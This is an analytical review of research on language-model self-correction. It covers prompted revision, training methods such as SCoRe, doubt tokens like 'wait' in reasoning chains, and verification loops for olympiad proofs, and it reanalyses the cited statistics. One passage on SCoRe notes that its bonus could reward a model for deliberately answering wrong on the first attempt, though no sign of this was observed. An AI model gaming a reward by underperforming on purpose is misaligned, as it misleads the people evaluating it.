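GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have the same break-even accuracy, meaning the initial accuracy at which revision corrects as many answers as it spoils. Revision makes GPT-3.5 Turbo more accurate because it starts below that level, but GPT-4 Turbo starts above it and becomes less accurate. Qwen2.5-72B almost never changes a right answer, so revision doesn't lower its accuracy, but it barely raises it either.

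Prompts that lead a model to repair more of its wrong answers usually also lead it to spoil more of its right ones. When Yang and colleagues urged Llama3-8B to look for errors, it repaired slightly more of its wrong answers (47.9%) but spoiled 22.3% of its right ones. By the identity, its accuracy would then be about 69%, lower than without revision. A prompt that encouraged confidence reduced spoiling to 6.5% and repairs to 32.9%, which would give an accuracy of about 76%.

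### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct an error deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and replace it with a correct one. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities separately in three models, using 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong solutions, asked the models whether the solutions contained an error, and then asked for a correction with and without a hint about where the error was. The models are old by the standards of 2026, and the problems are far easier than the AIME's.

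| Model | Wrong answers | Errors noticed (%) | Repaired without a hint (%) | Repaired with a hint (%) | Repaired in up to three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. It probably solved many problems again from scratch and sometimes got them right without identifying a mistake. The error-detection prompt also required the verdict before the explanation, so a model had to judge a solution before writing out any reasoning. The hints came from the model's own attempt to locate the error, so they added no outside information and could mislead the model when they were wrong. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from five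 to eight with them.

Li also argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat's repair rate has a 95% interval from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, and the breakdown of DeepSeek-Chat's errors (44%, 33% and 22%) cannot come from 30 errors, though it would fit nine.

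Li tested only wrong answers, so the study cannot show whether revision would have raised accuracy. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% at noticing errors. By the identity, revision would have lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score if it had changed more than 13.6% of the model's right answers to wrong ones. For DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94% of the time, the limit was only about 1%.

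A model can repeat the same kind of error even after being told that its answer is wrong. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight leading models of the time write trick questions under a set of rules and told them which questions had failed. The models explained the failures and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the models replaced only failed questions. In 97 of 120 cases, a new question broke the same kind of rule as the old one. Writing trick questions is, however, very different from solving competition problems.

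### From Self-Refine to the test of 2023

Interest in revision grew in 2023 with methods such as Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues. In Self-Refine, one model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for several rounds if necessary. Papers on these methods reported large gains on many tasks. Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind then examined where the gains came from.

Huang and colleagues found that two of the earlier methods had used the official answers to decide when to stop revising. This sets s to zero in the identity, so the score cannot fall and even random changes tend to raise it. They ran the procedure on GSM8K with and without the official answers, using all 1,319 test problems for GPT-3.5 and a sample of 200 for the other models.

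| Model | First answer (%) | Stopped when right (%) | One unaided round (%) | Two unaided rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about one point, which could be chance. GPT-4 solved 13 fewer problems out of 200 after two rounds of revision, and Llama-2's accuracy fell by about 25 points. These losses are harder to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct.

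Part of the loss in accuracy came from the prompts. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems with their answers, which suggests that there are some. When they instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, it scored 91.0% after one round, one fewer correct answer than on its first attempt. The same wording reduced Llama-2's first-round loss from 18.5 points to 4. This fits the later finding by Yang and colleagues that GPT-3.5 Turbo improved when they just repeated the question. The safest reading of the 2023 results is that unaided revision did not help on these problems and that prompts implying an error lowered accuracy.

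Huang and colleagues also objected that earlier comparisons had ignored how many responses each method used. Their own comparison, using GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, tested debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, against a vote among the same number of independent answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. When a single model revises its answer once, it needs three calls, for the answer, the review and the new answer. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% this way, while a vote among three answers from an earlier version of it scored 82.5%.

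A third flaw was a weak first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompts did not clearly ask for all of them until the revision stage. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the first attempts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision then lowered this to 75.1%.

### Errors in a model's own text

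Models may correct an error in someone else's work and miss the same error in their own. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical wrong solutions either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model go on writing. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to genuine mistakes that language models had made on harder mathematics problems. The study defines the blind spot as

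1 − (accuracy after an error of its own) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning the models reached the right answer about a third as often when the error was in their own reply as when it appeared elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were evidently able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

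Tsui attributes the gap to training data. Words such as "wait" or "hold on" are rare in ordinary fine-tuning data but common in reasoning models' chains of thought. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, although over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the planted errors with thinking mode on and 4.5% with it off.

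The experiment doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, which is a natural place to object, but after an error in its own reply, it is still partway through writing. A model asked to revise its answer also starts a new reply, so the request may avoid some of the blind spot.

Planted errors are also easier to correct than real ones, because the model might never have made them itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Models therefore seem to miss most of their real errors even when the errors appear to be someone else's. We would expect this if the errors were systematic, though some of the missed ones may have been beyond the model's knowledge.

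### Training a model to revise

Training might raise the repair rate without raising the spoiling rate, even if prompts cannot. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe and tested it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with 500 MATH problems. They first tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on corrected examples. STaR used the model's own revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, while Pair-SFT paired a wrong solution with a separately sampled right one. Variants of both added examples in which the first answer was already right. The table gives the results at temperature 0, with spoiling and repair rates calculated from the paper's figures.

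| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 9.7 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 14.5 |

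Fine-tuning, where it helped, mainly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why it didn't teach the model to correct more of its wrong answers. The first is that the training examples contained the original model's mistakes, and training changes the mistakes a model makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is that fine-tuned models learned to write the best first answer they could and then leave it almost unchanged.

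Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt lets the model practise on its current mistakes, but the model can still learn to repeat its first answer instead of correcting it. On the training problems, repeating a correct first answer earns as much reward as fixing a wrong one, and it is easier to learn. SCoRe has two training stages designed to prevent this.

1. The first stage rewards the model only if its second attempt is correct. A strong penalty keeps the token probabilities of the first attempt close to the original model's. The model cannot earn more by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on it.
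2. The second stage trains both attempts together. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), minus a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The constant α is ideally greater than 1.

With α = 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one scores 3, two right answers score 2, two wrong answers score 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. In principle, this could reward a model for deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. First attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model did this.

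After training with SCoRe, the model gained 4.4 points between its first and second attempts. It corrected 29 wrong answers and spoiled seven right ones, a net gain of more than three standard errors. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which is the difference between this gain and the untrained model's loss of 11.2 points. Much of that loss was due to the prompt, which stated that there might be an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the untrained model lost only 1.0 point.

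Reinforcement learning on only single attempts raised the first-attempt score to 61.8%. SCoRe's final score of 64.4% is 2.6 points higher, but it takes two attempts instead of one. Without the first stage, the final score was 61.4%, and without the bonus it was 62.6%. The bonus therefore made a difference of nine problems, which is too few to be sure that it helps.

With 32 solutions generated per problem, SCoRe gained 7.4 points over a single answer from a plain vote, and 10.5 points from sampling 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting. At the rates in the table, however, its break-even accuracy is about 86%, so it might not help a much stronger model unless it spoiled correct answers even less often.

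In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models from Meta's Llama family to judge each of their solutions and write another if they found it wrong. Most of the gain again came from better first answers. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52.2% to 61.0% on MATH-500, but its first solutions after training already scored 59.0%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the second solution added nothing.

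In *ThinkTwice*, Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler procedure. They alternate one GRPO step on solving problems with one on revising solutions. In the revision step, the model sees a random one of its own solutions and gets a reward if the revision ends in the right answer, with no extra reward for correcting a wrong solution. They trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B on MATH problems and sampled 32 solutions per test problem. The table shows pass@4 on the AIME.

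| Model | Training | Before revision (%) | After one revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 29.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO on solving only | 39.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | ThinkTwice | 44.1 | 60.4 |
| OLMo3-7B | none | 32.8 | 39.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | GRPO on solving only | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | ThinkTwice | 39.2 | 49.3 |

Training on revision clearly helped these models revise, but Qwen3-4B without this training also gained 16 points, far more than the earlier studies suggest. The second pass may give the model more room to finish a long solution. The gain may also reflect the use of pass@4, which can rise when answers become more varied even if the typical answer is no better. The table does not show how much a user who takes a single revised answer would gain.

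### Newer models and harder problems

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models at temperature 0 and found more gains than losses. The largest gains were on 234 logic puzzles in which a model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula holds. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, and revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On about 500 open-ended questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, gains ranged from 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.7 for DeepSeek V3.1.

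The BBEH result may partly reflect the same flaw that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. Stav and colleagues first prompted the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", then prompted it to critique the answer. Some models may therefore have reasoned at length only in the second step. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons before it answers anyway, gained least. The study did not compare revision with voting.

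When a model's accuracy is low, even poor revision can raise its score, because it has few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to fix. On their multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. Its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, though the increase is not statistically significant. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models with thinking off made 342 right answers wrong and corrected 233 wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. In most cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct.

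AIME problems are often harder to check than the logic puzzles. For the equation (x² − 5x + 5)^(x² − 9x + 20) = 1, a model can easily confirm that 1, 4 and 5 are solutions, but that check does not show that it has missed 2 and 3.

Zhao and colleagues applied Self-Refine to AIME 2024, with a single run per model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 60.0% without revision and 30.0% with it. The score was also 30.0% when the procedure used the official answers. If that version left correct answers alone, revision could not have lowered the score, so the first answers in the Self-Refine runs must have been worse than 60.0%. A difference in prompts or format may explain this, and the drop is weak evidence about revision itself.

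Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Think Twice*, sampling 32 chains per problem on AIME 2024. They discarded the reasoning from the first round, showed the model only its final answer and asked it to answer again.

| Model | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.3 | 82.1 |
| AM-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.8 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.0 | 75.1 |
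| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.9 | 58.4 |

Sampling noise could explain most of the individual gains, but all five models improved, by 2.5 points on average, so a small benefit is likely. QwQ-32B reached 83.1% after four rounds. Removing the old chain of thought may help because the model cannot follow the same faulty argument again. Some of the gain could also come from problems where the first chain ran out of tokens. Tian and colleagues do not report what a vote among the same number of answers would have scored.

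For the leading models of late 2026, revision raises scores on competition benchmarks only if it spoils very few right answers. On the BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro spoiled about 0.5% of its right answers and repaired 9.4% of its wrong ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of 95%. If a model that scores 98% on the AIME had the same rates, revision would lower its score to 97.7%. Jiao and colleagues saw a slight drop on AIME 2024 when they asked a leading model to refine its answers, though a difference that small could be chance.

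## Doubt and rechecking inside a single chain

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" and "let me check" without being asked to revise. In the divisor problem, a model might do this before giving any answer, when it notices the missing factor 7, or after reaching 103, when it adds 1, 81 and 21 again.

Some studies find that rechecking hardly ever changes a model's answer, while others find that models lose much of their accuracy when they stop expressing doubt. Both findings could be true if doubt changes the derivation before the first answer and later rechecking mostly repeats that derivation.

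### What rechecking adds after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion weights. They collected 3,427 chains from each model: 32 per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, four per problem on 83 AMC problems, and one per problem on MATH-500 and 675 OlympiadBench questions.

To find where a chain first reaches an answer, the researchers gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, the problem and the chain with its lines numbered. The model listed every line that stated an answer, or a value from which the answer followed by a trivial step such as taking a remainder. It did not have to solve the problem or judge whether the answers were right. People checked 426 of these candidate answers, from 100 chains, and accepted 94%.

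Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The table shows the percentage of first candidate answers and of final answers that were correct. The average also includes the AMC problems.

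| Model | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 → 90.6 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 85.8 → 86.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 78.4 → 82.6 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0 → 85.0 | 83.8 → 84.2 | 70.4 → 72.9 | 94.0 → 97.0 | 68.9 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 → 84.7 | 81.7 → 82.1 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 72.7 → 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 → 82.4 | 76.4 → 78.5 | 74.5 → 77.0 | 90.9 → 93.9 | 67.7 → 73.5 |
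| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 → 81.4 | 76.2 → 77.9 | 66.2 → 68.8 | 92.3 → 94.9 | 71.5 → 74.9 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 → 81.2 | 72.5 → 72.5 | 65.0 → 67.9 | 93.1 → 96.2 | 74.3 → 80.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 → 65.1 | 52.5 → 53.3 | 33.1 → 34.3 | 84.4 → 89.0 | 60.7 → 67.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 → 64.4 | 53.3 → 52.1 | 33.8 → 35.4 | 85.2 → 90.8 | 59.0 → 64.3 |

Reflections raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Kang and colleagues report that reflections used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, though the average token counts in their appendix give a range of 15% to 41%.

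The 90% figure makes rechecking look less useful than it is, because a right first answer leaves nothing to correct. Going by the averages in the table, rechecking removes a net 7% to 19% of the errors in first answers. But on the two AIME exams, the gain averages only 1.3 points, or about 4% of the errors. Most of the benefit comes from OlympiadBench and MATH-500, where an answer can be an expression instead of a whole number. Some of the corrections there may only have put a right answer into the required form.

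Chen and colleagues examined what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, each time by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Most models also rechecked less on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500, even though they were wrong more often on AIME. Magistral-Small, for example, stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers per chain on MATH-500 but only 3.9 on AIME 2024.

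Trying to stop a chain at its first answer saves tokens, but it can lower accuracy by more than rechecking adds. Kang and colleagues used a small model to monitor Qwen3-8B's chain and end it as soon as a candidate answer appeared. This saved 30% of the tokens and lowered the average score from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2024 the score fell by 4.2 points, although the first answers had been only 0.4 points less accurate than the final ones. The small model probably misclassified some intermediate results as answers and stopped those chains too early. A second small model, which predicted from the problem alone whether to allow more candidate answers, reduced the average loss to 2.9 points and the saving to 24.5%.

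### Rechecking as training material

Rechecking that does little for its own chain may still be useful for training. Kang and colleagues collected chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six training sets with different amounts of rechecking by cutting the chains at the first candidate answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. The original model then wrote a conclusion for each cut chain. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains covered 3,405 problems, while the one with the shortest covered 6,754.

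Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With Qwen3-8B's chains, the models trained on the most rechecking scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's chains, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from corrections. The gain appeared with both models' chains, but Kang and colleagues do not report repeating the training with other seeds, so a difference of this size could partly be training noise.

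They suggest that a chain with more rechecking shows the model several ways to solve the same problem. Practice at correcting mistakes does not seem to be the reason. In another experiment, they trained the two models on sets in which 0% to 100% of the chains contained a real correction. Each model's accuracy varied by only 1.7 points across these sets, with no trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right only 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the training set.

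Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It improved the first answers of MiroMind-M1, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflections by 0.1 points.

### Training a model not to express doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that expressed doubt is useful. They observe that ordinary language models often drift away from the right answer without writing an obvious contradiction. A model that reacts only to contradictions would then have no reason to turn back, but sometimes writing "wait, is that correct?" can prompt it to recheck its reasoning.

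They support this with a short proof. Let H be the model's uncertainty about the answer, given the chain so far, and H₀ its value at the start. Suppose that as long as H is above a threshold η, the model expresses doubt at each step with probability at least ρ, and that each expression of doubt lowers H by at least δ. Then the expected number of steps until H falls to η is at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

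With H₀ = 3 bits, η = 0.5, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this gives 500 steps. But the proof assumes that doubt is informative, which is the point in dispute. Low uncertainty also doesn't mean the model is right, since it could become certain of a wrong answer, such as 82.

The main experimental evidence comes from fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues told five models to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt", then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own chains that still reached the right answer. The table shows the AIME 2024 scores and the number of problems each score corresponds to.

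| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 5 → 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 5 → 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 15 → 9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 24 → 13 |

Every score is a multiple of 1/30, which is consistent with a single run, and Kim and colleagues do not state how many runs they did. In the earlier example with 15 easy and 15 hard problems, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 7.7 points. The drop from 50% to 30% would be 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drops of two problems would be less than one standard error, so chance could easily explain them.

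A more serious problem is that the two columns may come from different settings. According to the appendix, the score before training is the best of several results at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Scores after fine-tuning appear to come from temperature 0, which suits the R1-Distill models badly. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% at temperature 0, and 70.0% and 80.0% at two settings with temperature 0.7. If its 43.3% after fine-tuning comes from temperature 0, the loss at the same temperature is two problems instead of 11. The 80.0% also looks high by chance, since Tian and colleagues measured 72.0% for the same model with 32 chains per problem.

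The experiment also lacks a control model fine-tuned on 800 of its own ordinary chains. The training set contains only problems that the model could solve without hesitation, which are probably easier than average and have shorter solutions. Training on such chains might lower AIME scores even if doubt played no part. The drop in scores for the three models without reasoning training supports this concern, since they had little expressed doubt to lose. By Kim and colleagues' count, models of this kind corrected themselves on the way to a right answer in under 1% of chains. The cause of the drop matters for self-distillation, which can also remove expressed uncertainty.

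Kim and colleagues also tested the opposite change by fine-tuning models on LIMO, a set of 800 chains from stronger reasoning models, with an average of 77 uses of "wait" per chain. Scores rose for Qwen2.5-7B and two Qwen3 base models, by a factor of up to 2.6, but fell for several others. The chains also demonstrate better mathematics, so the gains are not clear evidence that doubt helps.

### Banning the words

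Setting the score of the token "wait" low enough stops a model from writing it, without any retraining. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words throughout the chain, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "check". They ran each exam five times. The table shows accuracy without and with the ban.

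| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Change in tokens on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | −14% |

Sampling noise could explain each of these changes in accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result on MATH-500, where penalizing such words left accuracy stable and cut about 1,000 tokens per response.

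However, the same ban lowered the AIME 2025 scores of three smaller models, Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, by more than 12 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because the smaller models learned by imitating a stronger model's chains and the larger ones by reinforcement learning. This distinction is imprecise, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only a short phase of reinforcement learning after its fine-tuning. Model size could also explain some of the difference.

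Kim and colleagues banned nine words in two R1-Distill models, and accuracy fell by around 10%. This fits the explanation based on training, since these models also learned by imitation. But the models sometimes worked around the ban by writing "hold on" or "let me verify". Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B also kept checking its work under a ban. On one AMC problem, it still discarded a false root and tested its solution in the original equations. Without the ban, it had derived the same algebra five times. A word ban therefore reduces checking without eliminating it, so unchanged accuracy under a ban does not show that a model has no need to doubt its work.

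A more selective ban gives a better idea of which doubts matter. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied rechecks that only affirm what the chain had already established. In chains by a small R1-Distill model, the first word of these rechecks tended to have a lower probability than that of other reflections, suggesting that the model could as easily have continued without rechecking. They therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold, and sampled eight chains per problem on AIME 2024.

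With a threshold of 0.7, the average score of five models fell by 0.7 points. With a threshold of 0.9, which also blocks many of the more probable uses of "wait", all five scores fell, by an average of 2.9 points. The individual changes are close to the noise, but the pattern suggests that models can do without the less probable rechecks and score lower when the more probable ones are blocked too.

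### Does the position of the doubt matter?

Two of these studies together support the idea that useful doubt mostly comes before the first answer. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for chains in which the model took a wrong path, corrected it and still reached the right answer. GPT-5 found them in 15.7% of Qwen3-8B's chains and 15.2% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's. In Kang and colleagues' tests of the same two models, accuracy rose by a net 4.6 and 4.9 points after the first answer, when weighted to match Kim and colleagues' mix of AIME, AMC and MATH-500 problems. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the successful corrections came before any answer. The estimate is rough, because the net gain subtracts right answers that the models later changed to wrong ones, and because the two teams used different models to read the chains.

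Even before the first answer, most doubts that arise without a visible error are unnecessary. Kim and colleagues checked such doubts in four reasoning models and found that, on average, only 24% came when the chain was on a wrong path. Liu and colleagues also found self-affirming rechecks early in chains, for example when a model checked that it had understood the problem.

Evidence on mid-chain changes of approach looks even worse. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) analysed over a million chains, mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters at different points in GRPO training. GPT-4o identified a change of strategy in 6.3% of them. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 14% of chains with such a change and 33% of chains without one. Problem difficulty explains part of the gap, but chains with a change were still about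 8 percentage points less accurate than other chains for the same problem.

This result does not show that changing course is harmful, because a model is more likely to change its approach when the first one has failed. Such chains would do worse even if every change helped. The models tested were also ordinary ones with a little reinforcement learning, which seldom correct themselves. The result is evidence against treating "wait" as a sign of insight, but it provides little evidence about doubt in models that write long chains.

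Other experiments show that doubt late in a chain can correct errors. Kim and colleagues cut wrong chains from two Qwen3 base models at various points and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the chains recovered. When the researchers cut chains 90% of the way through and added nothing, almost none recovered, so the phrase made the most difference near the end. Chen and colleagues cut 62 chains just after a wrong answer that DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct. They then asked for the cause of the error, alternatives and a new strategy, and the models corrected 43 of the answers.

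Both experiments used only chains already known to be wrong, so the same phrases might help less on a normal mix of correct and incorrect chains, as with prompted revision. But the results show that a model can still correct a chain that already contains an answer.

What a model does after expressing doubt may therefore matter more than where in the chain the doubt appears. If a chain has answered 82 to the divisor problem, repeating the sum 1 + 81 will confirm the mistake, but listing the divisors of 9! in a different way would turn up 21. Models from early 2025, at least, usually do the first kind of check once they have an answer. In MiniMax-M2, a newer model that Chen and colleagues tested, chains with more self-monitoring were more often right, but this was not the case for DeepSeek-R1.

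### An experiment to separate the explanations

The drop in scores after training on 800 confident chains still has two explanations. The models may have lost doubts that used to guide their derivations, or fine-tuning on short, easy solutions may have harmed them in some other way. Researchers could tell these apart by fine-tuning copies of one reasoning model on four versions of its own chains for the same problems, using the same number of training tokens for each.

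| Training chains | Expected score if early doubt steers the derivation | Expected score if fine-tuning itself does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chains | unchanged | lower |
| No doubt before the first answer | much lower | lower |
| No rechecking after the first answer | unchanged or slightly lower | lower |
| Neither | much lower | lower |

The method *First Try Matters* uses to find candidate answers would show where to divide each chain. The third row allows for a small loss because Kang and colleagues found that rechecking in the training data improves first answers. If removing doubt before the answer and removing rechecking after it lowered scores equally, while ordinary chains did no harm, expressed doubt would matter wherever it appeared in the chain.

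All four copies and the original model would need the same temperature and token limit, and the training would need several seeds. With 32 chains per problem on two AIME exams, the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error from sampling of about 1 point in the earlier example. That is small enough to detect a loss of 5 points, a quarter of the reported drop from 50% to 30%.

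## Separate checking steps for full proofs

A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but judging a proof requires reading it. Many systems for olympiad proofs use a separate language model call to do this. One call writes a solution, a second looks for errors, and a third revises the solution using the error report. The system repeats the last two steps until a solution passes the check or the budget runs out.

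### One loop, step by step

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built such a loop for the IMO from general models without retraining them.

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft. This mainly gives it more room, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens in step 1.
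3. A call with a different prompt checks the solution line by line, without repairing anything. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the proof doesn't establish it.
4. Optionally, another call reviews the list and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The model revises the solution using the list, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five checks, and gives up if serious faults persist.

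Suppose a draft proof tries to maximise x²y + y²z + z²x for non-negative numbers with sum 3, assumes that the maximum occurs when all three are equal, and answers 3. A careful checker would report a justification gap, and one that tried x = 2, y = 1, z = 0 would find the value 4 and report a critical error. But if the checker also accepts the assumption as plausible, the wrong proof passes.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Balunović and colleagues measured scores of 21% to 38% when each model instead chose the best of its own 32 attempts. But the loop used far more computation. Dang and colleagues estimate that it may need up to 100 restarts of about 20 rounds each. On a 2025 contest for university students, Balunović and colleagues measured 94.5% for the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57.7% for the model alone.

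Expert graders found a smaller gain on a harder test. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, whose advanced set has 30 problems worth seven points each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6% alone and 24.8% in the loop, a gain of 15 points out of 210. Thirteen of those points came from 12 problems based on the 2024 IMO and the 2025 US olympiad, and only two came from the 18 new problems. The loop may therefore help much less when a problem is unfamiliar, though the number of problems is small.

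### How the checker's errors set the final error rate

A checker can accept a wrong proof or reject a right one. Let q be the share of drafts that are right, α the rate of false acceptances among wrong drafts and β the rate of false rejections among right ones. If the system keeps producing independent drafts until one passes, the chance that the accepted proof is wrong is

(1 − q)α / [(1 − q)α + q(1 − β)]

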